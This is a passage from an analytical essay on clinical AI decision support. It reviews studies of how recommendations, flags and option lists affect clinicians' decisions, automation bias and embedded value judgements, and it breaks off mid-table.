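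sensitivity = |score with the preference − score without it| / 4

The 4 is the largest possible shift, so a move from 3 to 2 gives a sensitivity of 0.25. Because this formula ignores direction, Basu also counted how often the score moved in the expected direction. Eight of the 12 statements had an expected direction. For example, a patient who wanted the safest option should get a less aggressive recommendation.

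| Model | Average score with no stated preference | Average shift in points | Statements with the expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 started at a score of 4 on the heart case and 3 on the cancer case, while Claude started at 2 on both. A hospital that picks one of these models may therefore also be picking a default attitude to treatment. Statements about risk and quality of life shifted the scores most.

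The model marked the patient's values as acknowledged in every usable response to a stated preference, but its advice shifted on average by only 13% to 27% of the maximum. (The paper's text also gives a range of 3% to 7%, which contradicts its tables.) A physician who reads that the software has considered the patient's wishes should not take this as evidence that those wishes changed the advice much.

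Basu then tried six changes to the instructions, using only GPT-5.2 and the heart case. Two raised the number of expected shifts from four to five out of eight. One required the model to score each treatment on several criteria, weighted by the patient's values, and the other required it to report its default leanings first. Two more changes, giving worked examples and asking what it would recommend to a patient with opposite values, made the shifts larger but not correct more often. Requiring the model to list the patient's values before answering made the shifts slightly smaller. The sixth sent the recommendation to a second AI for review, but Basu recorded the reviewer's comments without using them to revise anything, so this hardly tested whether review helps.

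None of the six instructions produced a statistically significant change, and one extra correct shift on one case is too little to show that any of them works.

The main study is also small, as Basu acknowledges. It had two cases and one run per condition, and the models scored themselves. A model could change its recommendation without changing its score, or the reverse. A small shift can also be appropriate. If a patient with chest pain urgently needs a test, a preference for natural remedies should barely change the advice. No clinicians judged how much each recommendation should have changed, so the study shows that the models respond differently but not which responds best.

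### Values in descriptive output

Zeiser's remaining remedy is descriptive advice. A system might classify a mole as potentially cancerous and leave the physician and patient to decide whether to remove it, watch it or do nothing. This keeps the most obvious value judgements with people, but Zeiser objects that developers have already made others in choosing what to measure, how to collect and organise the data, and what standard of fairness to apply.

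The threshold for a warning flag shows how such a choice can affect a patient. Suppose a hospital's software flags any patient whose risk of deteriorating overnight is above 10%. A man on a general ward has a risk of 12%, so a flag appears beside his name. The night doctor is covering 40 patients and visits the flagged ones first. She finds him breathless and moves him to intensive care. If the hospital had set the threshold at 15% to reduce false alarms, he would not have been flagged, and the doctor would have left him to sleep until the morning round. The software recommends nothing in either case, but the threshold determines whether she sees him that night.

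A threshold implies a view about which error is worse. Let *M* be the harm of missing a patient who deteriorates and *V* the harm of an unnecessary visit, which includes the time it takes from other patients. If the risk estimates are accurate, a flag is worth showing when:

risk × *M* > (1 − risk) × *V*

At the threshold *t* the two sides are equal, so *M*/*V* = (1 − *t*)/*t*. A threshold of 10% treats a missed patient as nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and a threshold of 15% as a little under six times as bad. The hospital's choice has this effect even if it never thought about it in these terms. A doctor who considers a missed patient 20 times as bad would want a flag at about 5%. If she relies on the hospital's flags, she is working to a standard she would reject. Courts face a similar choice when they decide what score makes a defendant high risk.

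The hospital could show the percentage for every patient and let the doctor apply her own threshold. That would remove this value judgement from the software, but the doctor would have 40 numbers to read. The software would still contain a judgement about what to measure. A risk of death, for example, does not measure the singing teacher's chance of keeping her voice.

Even a routine laboratory figure can contain a contested judgement. Doctors estimate kidney function with an equation based on a blood test, and the result helps determine who is eligible for a transplant. Yu and colleagues recount that, until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate for whether the patient was Black, because this made it more accurate. In 2020 major hospitals began to object, partly out of concern that the adjustment delayed access to transplants. A national task force then recommended a new equation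 without race, to balance accuracy with fairness. Neither equation produces a recommendation, but the choice between them affects who can have a transplant.

These examples weaken the claim that descriptive advice is neutral, but they don't show that it is as value-laden as a recommendation. A physician who sees the predicted survival and effect on the voice can still apply the teacher's priorities. If she sees only a ranking by survival, she first has to notice that it leaves those priorities out. Zeiser accepts that people cannot avoid relying on value judgements made by others, including the scientists whose studies they read. He suggests that attributability is a matter of degree and depends on how much of the value judgement users unknowingly hand over and how closely the system's values match their own.

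### The clinician's own values

The argument so far may be too favourable to clinicians, because a surgeon who cares above all about survival can steer the singing teacher towards surgery without any software. That decision would be fully attributable to the surgeon but just as wrong for the teacher. The study of head and neck cancer teams describes a paternalistic route of this kind, in which the team gives its recommendation assuming that the patient will accept it. Zeiser recognises that protecting the decision-maker's agency and protecting the patient's autonomy are separate aims, although ideally a physician serves both by helping the patient act on her own values. When these aims conflict over a treatment that only the patient has to live with, her values should take priority.

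Software also has the advantage that it can make these values explicit. If a program records that a year of life without a voice is worth 0.8 of a year with one, anyone can read the number, dispute it and change it. Clinicians seldom write down such a figure and may not know their own.

That advantage is limited to programs that keep probabilities and values apart. A language model's values are spread across billions of numerical parameters, where nobody can read them in this way. People can still test language models from outside. Basu gave each model the same patient 13 times with different wishes, which would be difficult with a physician who remembered the case. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposal to publish such results on a label for each system. A label might show that a model's recommendations match the views of most insurers but not those of most patients.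 Basu's scores suggest that one figure per model would not be enough, since GPT-5.2 was more aggressive in one specialty than in the other.

The argument from values is therefore a reason to reject recommendations whose weights are hidden or fixed, but not all recommendations. A program that asked the teacher about her voice, showed her both survival figures and then recommended radiotherapy would be prescriptive, but the decision could still be more her own than if she had deferred to her surgeon.

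## How advice steers a clinician who is free to ignore it

A recommendation can reflect a patient's priorities and still be wrong about her condition. Her safety then depends on the clinician rejecting it, which he is usually free to do. But advice can change what he looks for and believes before he decides whether to follow it, and his freedom to reject it does little to protect her if he no longer sees a reason to.

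### From suggestion to decision

If the physician treating the septic woman with heart failure opens her record before he examines her, the recommendation to start norepinephrine and give no more fluid becomes his starting point. If he had examined her first, he could have compared the recommendation with his own view. A physician interviewed for *Nothing works without the doctor*, a study of an AI decision support system, said its risk prediction "immediately gives me a direction in which I think." Many of the other physicians preferred to finish their own assessment and then use the system's output to question it.

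The starting point affects where he looks next. A recommendation to start norepinephrine leads him to consider whether to start it, so he checks for reasons not to, such as a disturbed heart rhythm. He is less likely to think of a small trial of fluid or to ask the daughter about her mother's tablets. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, saw a related habit when clinicians worked through complex written cases with a language model. The clinicians readily described the case in detail, but often scanned the answer for a single confirming point and moved on.

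The recommendation also gives him a justification. If a colleague asks why he withheld fluid, he can cite the woman's heart failure and a predicted risk of 34% instead of 38%. To give more fluid, he would have to make his own argument from conflicting evidence, and if she got worse, he might have to defend overriding the recommendation, perhaps in court.

Refusing the advice also takes more work than accepting it. The clinician can accept with one click, but to refuse responsibly he has to examine the patient's lungs, choose another treatment and write down his reasons while other patients wait. On a busy night, it is easiest to accept anything that doesn't look clearly wrong.

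Advice can change a decision that a physician has already made. In a simulated intensive care unit, physicians prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses before seeing an AI's suggestion. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that they changed the prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the suggestion. This figure measures the suggestion's influence but does not show whether the new doses were better or worse.

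### Labels that affect what physicians learn

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians enough information to discover that an AI was wrong. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 patients with a fictitious rare disease, one at a time. The physicians read that an AI had classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug still under development and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. They chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

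The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The researchers took the 50-point difference as the drug's true effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
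|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and rated the drug as more effective for them. In the second, they also judged a useless drug to have a substantial effect. The labels were descriptive advice because they recommended no action, but they still influenced treatment.

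One likely reason is that following the labels influenced which evidence the physicians collected, making it harder to discover that the labels were wrong. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients. About 16 of those she treated would have recovered, as would four or five of the six or seven she left untreated. She had to compare these two recovery rates to discover that the drug did nothing, but the untreated rate was based on very few patients.

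Thin evidence can't fully explain this. The average physician treated about 11 of the patients with the low-sensitivity label and left 19 untreated, which allows a better comparison. The average rating for them was still 47. People often credit useless treatments when most patients get better anyway. Because neither experiment included a group without labels, we can't tell how much of this overestimate was due to the AI. The gap between the two kinds of patient is stronger evidence of the AI's influence, because they differed only in their labels.

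Following the labels may also have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and medical training teaches them not to abandon an established classification after a few dozen cases. Vinas and her colleagues accept this, but reply that the effectiveness ratings, at least, should have reflected the recoveries the physicians saw. In the first experiment, physicians' trust in the AI and their attitudes to AI in general did not significantly predict how often they gave the drug or how strongly the labels affected their choices. Asking physicians whether they trust the system may therefore not show a hospital which of them are most open to influence.

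### Moving part of the way towards a wrong answer

A wrong figure can also mislead clinicians who reject it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. The percentage matters because genetic tests can miss a mutation when a sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers used a cut-off of 25%, the minimum for one such test.

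Each expert estimated 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that the researchers had trained, and it made substantial errors on about half the images.

They then calculated how much weight the experts gave to each figure:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

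Suppose an expert first estimates 20% and the AI's figure is 40%. Without its constant, the formula gives a final estimate of 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.6%. Although she rejected 40% as too high, her estimate has crossed the 25% line. If her first estimate was right, the laboratory may run the test on an unsuitable sample and miss a mutation that affects the patient's treatment.

Giving weight to a second opinion can be sensible. When the experts saw the AI's figure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But they also moved towards the AI's figure when it was poor, although less strongly.

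With the AI's help, the experts' estimates became more accurate on average, but the AI looked less helpful at the 25% cut-off. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with its help, experts followed its advice from one side of the cut-off to the other, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38.

Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 cases, out of 560 estimates, as a 7% rate of automation bias, close to the 6% to 11% that an older review found in other specialties. The 560 include estimates for which the AI was on the correct side of the line and could not cause this kind of error, so the risk when it was wrong must have been higher. But the 7% could overstate the AI's effect, because experts might have changed some answers on a second look even without AI, and no comparison group repeated the task unaided.

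Time pressure strengthened the anchoring. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. In each condition, 19 correct answers were lost, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. That difference is uncertain because there were so few cases.

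More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a clinician's confidence in an AI-assisted answer doesn't show that she has checked it.

### Training and explanations

Hospitals might hope to prevent over-reliance by teaching physicians how AI fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included critically evaluating their output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, NEJM Clinician reports.

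Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, while those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The course did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because all of them had taken it.

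The gap also overstates the harm the errors did. The comparison group received good advice, which probably raised its scores, so some of the 14 points may reflect the lack of good advice rather than automation bias. A third group with no recommendations would have separated the two effects.

A larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, was more reassuring about physicians. In it, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images with several kinds of AI help. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation written by a language model.

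Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% with the prediction alone and by 21.1% with the explanation. When the AI was right, the explanation helped them more than the other formats did. They apparently treated a fluent explanation as a reason to agree, whether or not it was sound. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

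MIT reports that the AI's errors did not mislead the physicians in the same way. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and 17.7% with an explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help them decide when to ask for a second opinion.

The two studies may disagree because physicians can check some kinds of advice more easily than others. A physician who doubts a claim about a skin lesion can look at the image again. An error in a written diagnostic argument may be harder to find, especially when researchers designed it to be plausible. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, expertise may protect physicians from bad advice only when they can compare the advice with something they know how to judge.

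### Thinking before accepting

According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the findings on skin disease suggest that interfaces should require users to commit to a first hypothesis before they see the AI's output. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes users think before they accept an answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known early test of cognitive forcing. About 200 online participants chose substitutes for ingredients in meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One interface required them to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with interfaces that showed a suggestion and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate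 it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others. A hospital that introduced cognitive forcing might therefore annoy its staff and give the least help to those who are less inclined to think hard, even though they need it most.

In a small part of their study, Rahdari and colleagues tried a less obtrusive approach, in which five clinicians wrote a note to a specialist, as they might in ordinary practice, and then used it as their prompt to the language model. These clinicians engaged with the answers more critically than the seven who had used the model as they liked. The groups were very small, and the interview study did not establish whether the clinicians' decisions improved.

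Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if the physician or the AI gives an opinion first. Seventy US physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary reference works, and then entered their answers into the system. In both groups, the AI could summarise where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

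| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing any AI analysis | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. This result goes against the expectation that clinicians do best when they think before consulting the AI.

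The quality of the AI may explain this. Anchoring on an analysis that would score 87% on its own usually moves a physician in the right direction. Unlike the team in Pakistan, the researchers didn't insert errors, so the trial provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is badly wrong.

The physicians' answers also anchored the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, and in 3% when the AI answered first. The researchers had instructed the AI to disregard the physician's answers. Physicians who answered first therefore often received a second opinion that partly repeated their own. A system could avoid this by completing its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, and showing the analysis only after the physician has answered.

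The physicians who answered first still gained from the AI. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of the rise may have come from looking at the case again, because the 75% baseline is the score for the same physicians' first answers.

Committing to a diagnosis first can also leave clinicians too attached to it. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* describes a study in which clinicians diagnosed ear images before seeing an AI's answer. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer in 33 of those 46 cases, so following the AI can explain at most 13 of them. Clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis 104 times and were right in only 33 of those cases. With an AI this accurate, under-reliance probably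 did more harm than automation bias.

A system could warn physicians which recommendations to doubt, instead of making them think harder about every case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

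The traffic light is itself advice, and it works only if the models behind it don't make the same mistake. Other models may catch errors that researchers insert into one model's answer more easily than errors that language models make naturally, which may come from gaps in medical knowledge that the models share. If the light shows green on a shared error, it could make automation bias worse.

### Reviewing the clinician's own plan

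Software can also wait for the clinician's work and comment only when it finds a problem. This leaves the first assessment to the clinician and gives them fewer suggestions to consider.

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool of this kind called AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that an earlier version gave feedback only when the clinician asked for it. The later version runs in the background. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, a language model reads each note as the clinician types and flags concerns about the diagnosis or treatment with a green, yellow or red alert. The clinician decides what to change, and the patient never sees the tool.

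In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Bilal Mateen, Alastair Denniston and others report a randomised trial of the tool. The trial took place at 16 clinics and involved 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers gave the tool to 52 of them, while the other 51 used the same electronic records without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

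Reviewers who did not know which clinicians had used AI Consult judged that those with the tool wrote more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose sounder treatment plans. But experts found treatment failure within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, according to the medical education service ReachMD. The difference was not statistically significant.

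Because failure was rare, even a trial of this size could have missed a modest effect. If the groups were equal in size and patients' outcomes were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.6 percentage points. The result would then be compatible with anything from about 0.4 points fewer failures to 0.8 points more. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes.

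Two weeks may also be too short to detect some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Penda clinician, referred a child to a specialist after an alert from the tool. She said she would otherwise have sent the child home. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started medication, and the child may need surgery. A diagnosis like this could matter a great deal over several years without changing the 14-day failure rate. However, this is one story from a clinician who liked the tool, and the trial does not show that such cases were common enough to improve patients' health overall.

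Better diagnoses and plans are still valuable, and antibiotic-related costs were lower with the tool. But the trial compared AI Consult with no AI, so it cannot show that reviewing a clinician's plan works better than recommending one from the start. The benefit may also be smaller elsewhere. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes a caution that the findings need testing in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

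### An alert that blocked the order

A clinician can ignore a red light in AI Consult, but a hard stop takes that choice away. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) describes the consequences in an older trial. The alert did not use AI, but it raises the same question of how forceful an alert should be.

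The study concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Taken together, they can cause dangerous bleeding. At two academic medical centres in Philadelphia, the researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians either to usual practice or to an alert that blocked nearly all orders combining the two drugs. They counted a response as successful if the clinician went ten minutes without reordering the drug that had triggered the alert.

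With the block, clinicians responded as intended to 111 of 194 alerts (57%), compared with 20 of 148 (14%) in usual practice. But the trial ended early after four patients in the alert group had their treatment delayed, two of whom needed the antibiotic and two warfarin.

At the usual rate, clinicians would have responded as intended to about 26 of those 194 alerts, so the block stopped roughly 85 additional orders. The trial measured what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled. Stopping an order does not always prevent a serious bleed, because many patients can take both drugs without one, particularly if their physician monitors their clotting and adjusts the dose.

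Let *b* be the chance that one of these stopped orders would have caused a serious bleed. The block would have prevented 85*b* bleeds and caused four delays. If a delay is as harmful as a bleed, the block does more good than harm only when *b* is above 4/85, or about 5%. If a bleed is five times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 1%. The researchers may have missed some delays, which would raise both thresholds.

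The four delayed patients were broken-leg cases. The rule did not account for their need for immediate treatment, and the block kept their clinicians from acting on it in time. A hospital could keep much of the protection by letting a clinician release the order at once in an emergency and having a pharmacist review the reason afterwards. But the block would then be easier to bypass, so it would probably stop fewer dangerous orders.

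## Describing, listing options or recommending: the direct comparisons

Most of the experiments so far compared clinicians who had advice with clinicians who had none, or varied the timing of the advice. They don't show whether the same output works better as a description, a list of options or a recommendation. Three randomised experiments varied the form. One favours describing, one listing options and one recommending, so the form alone cannot explain the results.

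### A flag or a recommendation

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested whether a biased AI influences people less when it gives a description instead of a recommendation. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

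For each emergency, the researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group of participants decided without AI. The other four saw suggestions from either a biased or an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model. The biased version suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, and the researchers needed only 2,000 short training sentences to create this bias. Two groups saw prescriptive advice, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help." The other two saw descriptive advice, which flagged a risk of violence and showed no flag when the prescriptive advice would have recommended medical help.

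Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts were significantly more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. Both groups were significantly more likely to do so when they received biased recommendations, but neither was when they received biased flags.

The clinicians' results below are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. For example, if clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called them for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation.

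| Effect on clinicians' odds of calling the police (95% confidence interval) | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| African-American rather than white, biased AI | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Muslim rather than religion not mentioned, biased AI | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Biased AI suggests the police | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
| Unbiased AI suggests the police | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |

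The third row is the clearest evidence for flags. Clinicians followed the biased AI's recommendations but ignored its flags, and the two intervals are far apart. The evidence on disparities is less decisive, because a significant result and a non-significant one can be close together. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that the difference between recommendations and flags was larger than chance would explain for Muslim men, but not for African-American men.

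Flags seem to have reduced the influence of good advice as well as bad (last row). If clinicians would otherwise have called the police in 30% of cases, a recommendation from the unbiased AI would raise this to about 54%, and a flag to about 40%. The two intervals for clinicians overlap, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Non-experts did not significantly follow the unbiased flags.

It is unclear why clinicians followed the unbiased flags and not the biased ones. Adam and colleagues point out that the biased AI suggested calling the police more often, which clinicians may have found unreasonable. If that is the reason, a biased system that raised few flags might have gone unnoticed. Besides the difference in wording, the recommendation group read a message about every call, while the flag group read one about only some calls.

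The study measured disparities and how far people followed the AI, but not whether each decision was right, so it doesn't show whether flags led to better decisions overall. The summaries also stated race and religion openly, which may have made participants more cautious and made their unaided decisions look fairer than they would be in practice.

### What weaker advice gains and loses

Less forceful advice should lead people to abandon fewer right answers, but it should also correct fewer wrong ones. A simple model shows when the first effect outweighs the second.

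Suppose an expert working alone would be right in a share *h* of cases, the system would be right in a share *q*, and the two err independently. Advice can correct the expert when she is wrong and the system is right, which happens in *q*(1 − *h*) of cases. Let *a* be the share of these errors that she corrects. Advice can mislead her when she is right and the system is wrong, which happens in (1 − *q*)*h* of cases. Let *b* be the share of these right answers that she abandons. Then:

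net gain = *q*(1 − *h*)*a* − (1 − *q*)*hb*

Experiments can measure both *a* and *b*. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of reliance on AI, measures relative AI reliance, which corresponds to *a*, and relative self-reliance, which corresponds to 1 − *b*. Both measures count only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds that there is still little research on their validity across different fields.

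A hypothetical expert is right in 70% of cases. Strong advice, perhaps a recommendation, leads her to correct half of her correctable errors (*a* = 0.5) and abandon 30% of her threatened right answers (*b* = 0.3). With weak advice, perhaps a flag, she corrects 20% and abandons 5%.

If the system is right 80% of the time, then in 1,000 cases it could correct the clinician in 240 and mislead her in 140. Strong advice corrects 120 errors and turns 42 right answers wrong, a net gain of 78 right answers. Weak advice corrects 48 errors and turns seven right answers wrong, a net gain of 41. If the system is right only half the time, it could correct her in 150 cases and mislead her in 350, and strong advice then causes more errors than it corrects.

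| Change in the expert's accuracy, in percentage points | System right in 80% of cases | System right in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Strong advice | +7.8 | −3.0 |
| Weak advice | +4.1 | +1.25 |

With these numbers, strong advice is better than weak advice when the system is right more than about 66% of the time. Below about 58%, the expert does worse with strong advice than she would alone, but weak advice still helps her until the system's accuracy drops to about 37%.

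The thresholds also depend on the expert. If she were right in 90% of cases, strong advice from even the system that is right 80% of the time would lower her accuracy by 1.4 points, while weak advice would raise it by 0.7. A hospital could therefore have good reason to show a recommendation to junior doctors and only a flag to specialists.

The assumption of independent errors is often false, because hard cases tend to be hard for both the expert and the system. Suppose they are both right in 50 more of the 1,000 cases than independence implies, and both wrong in 50 more. The 80% system could then correct her in 190 cases and mislead her in 90, and the gain from strong advice falls from 78 to 68. The form of the advice matters less the more often the two make the same mistakes.

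The model fits the crisis-call experiment reasonably well. Participants already treated the men even-handedly, so a biased AI had much more room to worsen their decisions than to improve them, and the weaker form did less harm.

### Several options instead of one

Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, found that a list of options pushed clinicians more than a single suggestion did, even though a list leaves more of the choice to them. Their trial tested the kind of alert that appears in an electronic record and involved no AI model.

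The researchers gave 402 US primary care physicians two written cases, each with an existing treatment plan. In one, a patient with hip arthritis was due to see a surgeon, and the alternative was to start a new anti-inflammatory drug as well. In the other, a patient with back pain had asked for three more days of oxycodone, an opioid. When the physician began the order, an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. Half of the physicians saw one alternative in each case, and the other half saw two for the hip and two, three or four for the back.

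| Decisions in which the physician chose an alternative | One alternative | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Both cases | 44.0% | 62.1% |

The overall difference was statistically significant (adjusted odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30). Some increase might be expected even if physicians paid little attention, because random choice would lead them to leave the existing plan half the time with one alternative and two-thirds of the time with two. Random choice would also have kept raising the figure with each added alternative, to 80% with four, but in the back pain case physicians chose an alternative 55% of the time with two, 59% with three and 55% with four.

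Every alternative on the lists was an anti-inflammatory drug with similar benefits and risks, so a physician who saw three of them saw much the same suggestion three times. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have grouped the drugs together and taken their number as an implicit recommendation. They cite an earlier experiment in which physicians chose aggressive treatments 11 percentage points less often when the form put those treatments on a single line and listed the preferred ones separately.

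Earlier studies of the hip case had different results. In *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) found that family physicians were 19 percentage points less likely to prescribe a drug when they had two to choose from instead of one. They concluded that the difficulty of choosing between the drugs had led some physicians to prescribe neither. In *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski repeated the scenario with other physicians and found that the number of drugs made no difference. Across versions of the case, adding a second option has therefore reduced, increased or had no effect on the chance that physicians change the plan.

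In the newer trial, women made up 58% of the physicians who saw one alternative and 41% of those who saw more. Random assignment would not usually produce a gap this large, and the main analysis did not adjust for it. We have no particular reason to think the imbalance caused the result, but it makes repeating the trial more worthwhile.

The trial also has limited bearing on safety because the researchers chose only suitable alternatives. None of the advice was wrong, so the harm term in the formula was zero by design, and the form of advice that influences physicians most will then always look best. Replacing an opioid with a safer drug is often desirable, but the researchers wrote both cases so that keeping the existing plan was also reasonable.

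### Poor advice in hard cases

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested recommendations and lists of options when much of the advice was wrong. They first measured how good their sepsis model was.

For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar cases in its records and groups them by the treatment they received over the next four hours. The 12 possible plans combine four choices about fluid with three about vasopressors. The model recommends the plan whose patients died least often in hospital. Like the earlier studies of fluid volume, this comparison is observational, so the plan with the lowest death rate is not necessarily the best.

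The researchers applied the model to 6,928 patients it had not seen in training. They estimated how its recommendations would have performed by giving extra weight to patients whose actual treatment matched those recommendations. They scored survival as +15 points and death as −15, with small adjustments for changes in organ function. The model's recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the original clinicians' decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61).

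This advantage disappeared in some complex cases. The model's estimated score was 2.98 points below the clinicians' among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, and 1.43 points below among patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. Both intervals include zero, so neither difference establishes that the model was worse than the clinicians. But its performance relative to theirs was significantly poorer in each of these groups than in the remaining patients. It was not significantly poorer in the most severely ill patients, which suggests that the difficulty came from conflicting evidence rather than severity alone.

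The researchers then ran an experiment with 228 US critical care physicians, each of whom chose treatments for between four and six complex patients. They had registered its design in advance. For each patient, the physicians picked one of 14 to 16 plans, which included some conditional ones, such as starting a vasopressor only if a little fluid had no effect. They worked without AI on one randomly chosen case. On the others, each physician saw one of three forms of advice:

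- **Recommended treatment:** the plan with the lowest predicted risk of death
- **Options to consider:** the two or three plans with the lowest risk
- **Options to avoid:** the one to three plans with the highest risk

Five sepsis specialists, who never saw the AI's output, had scored every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest score for that patient.

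| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
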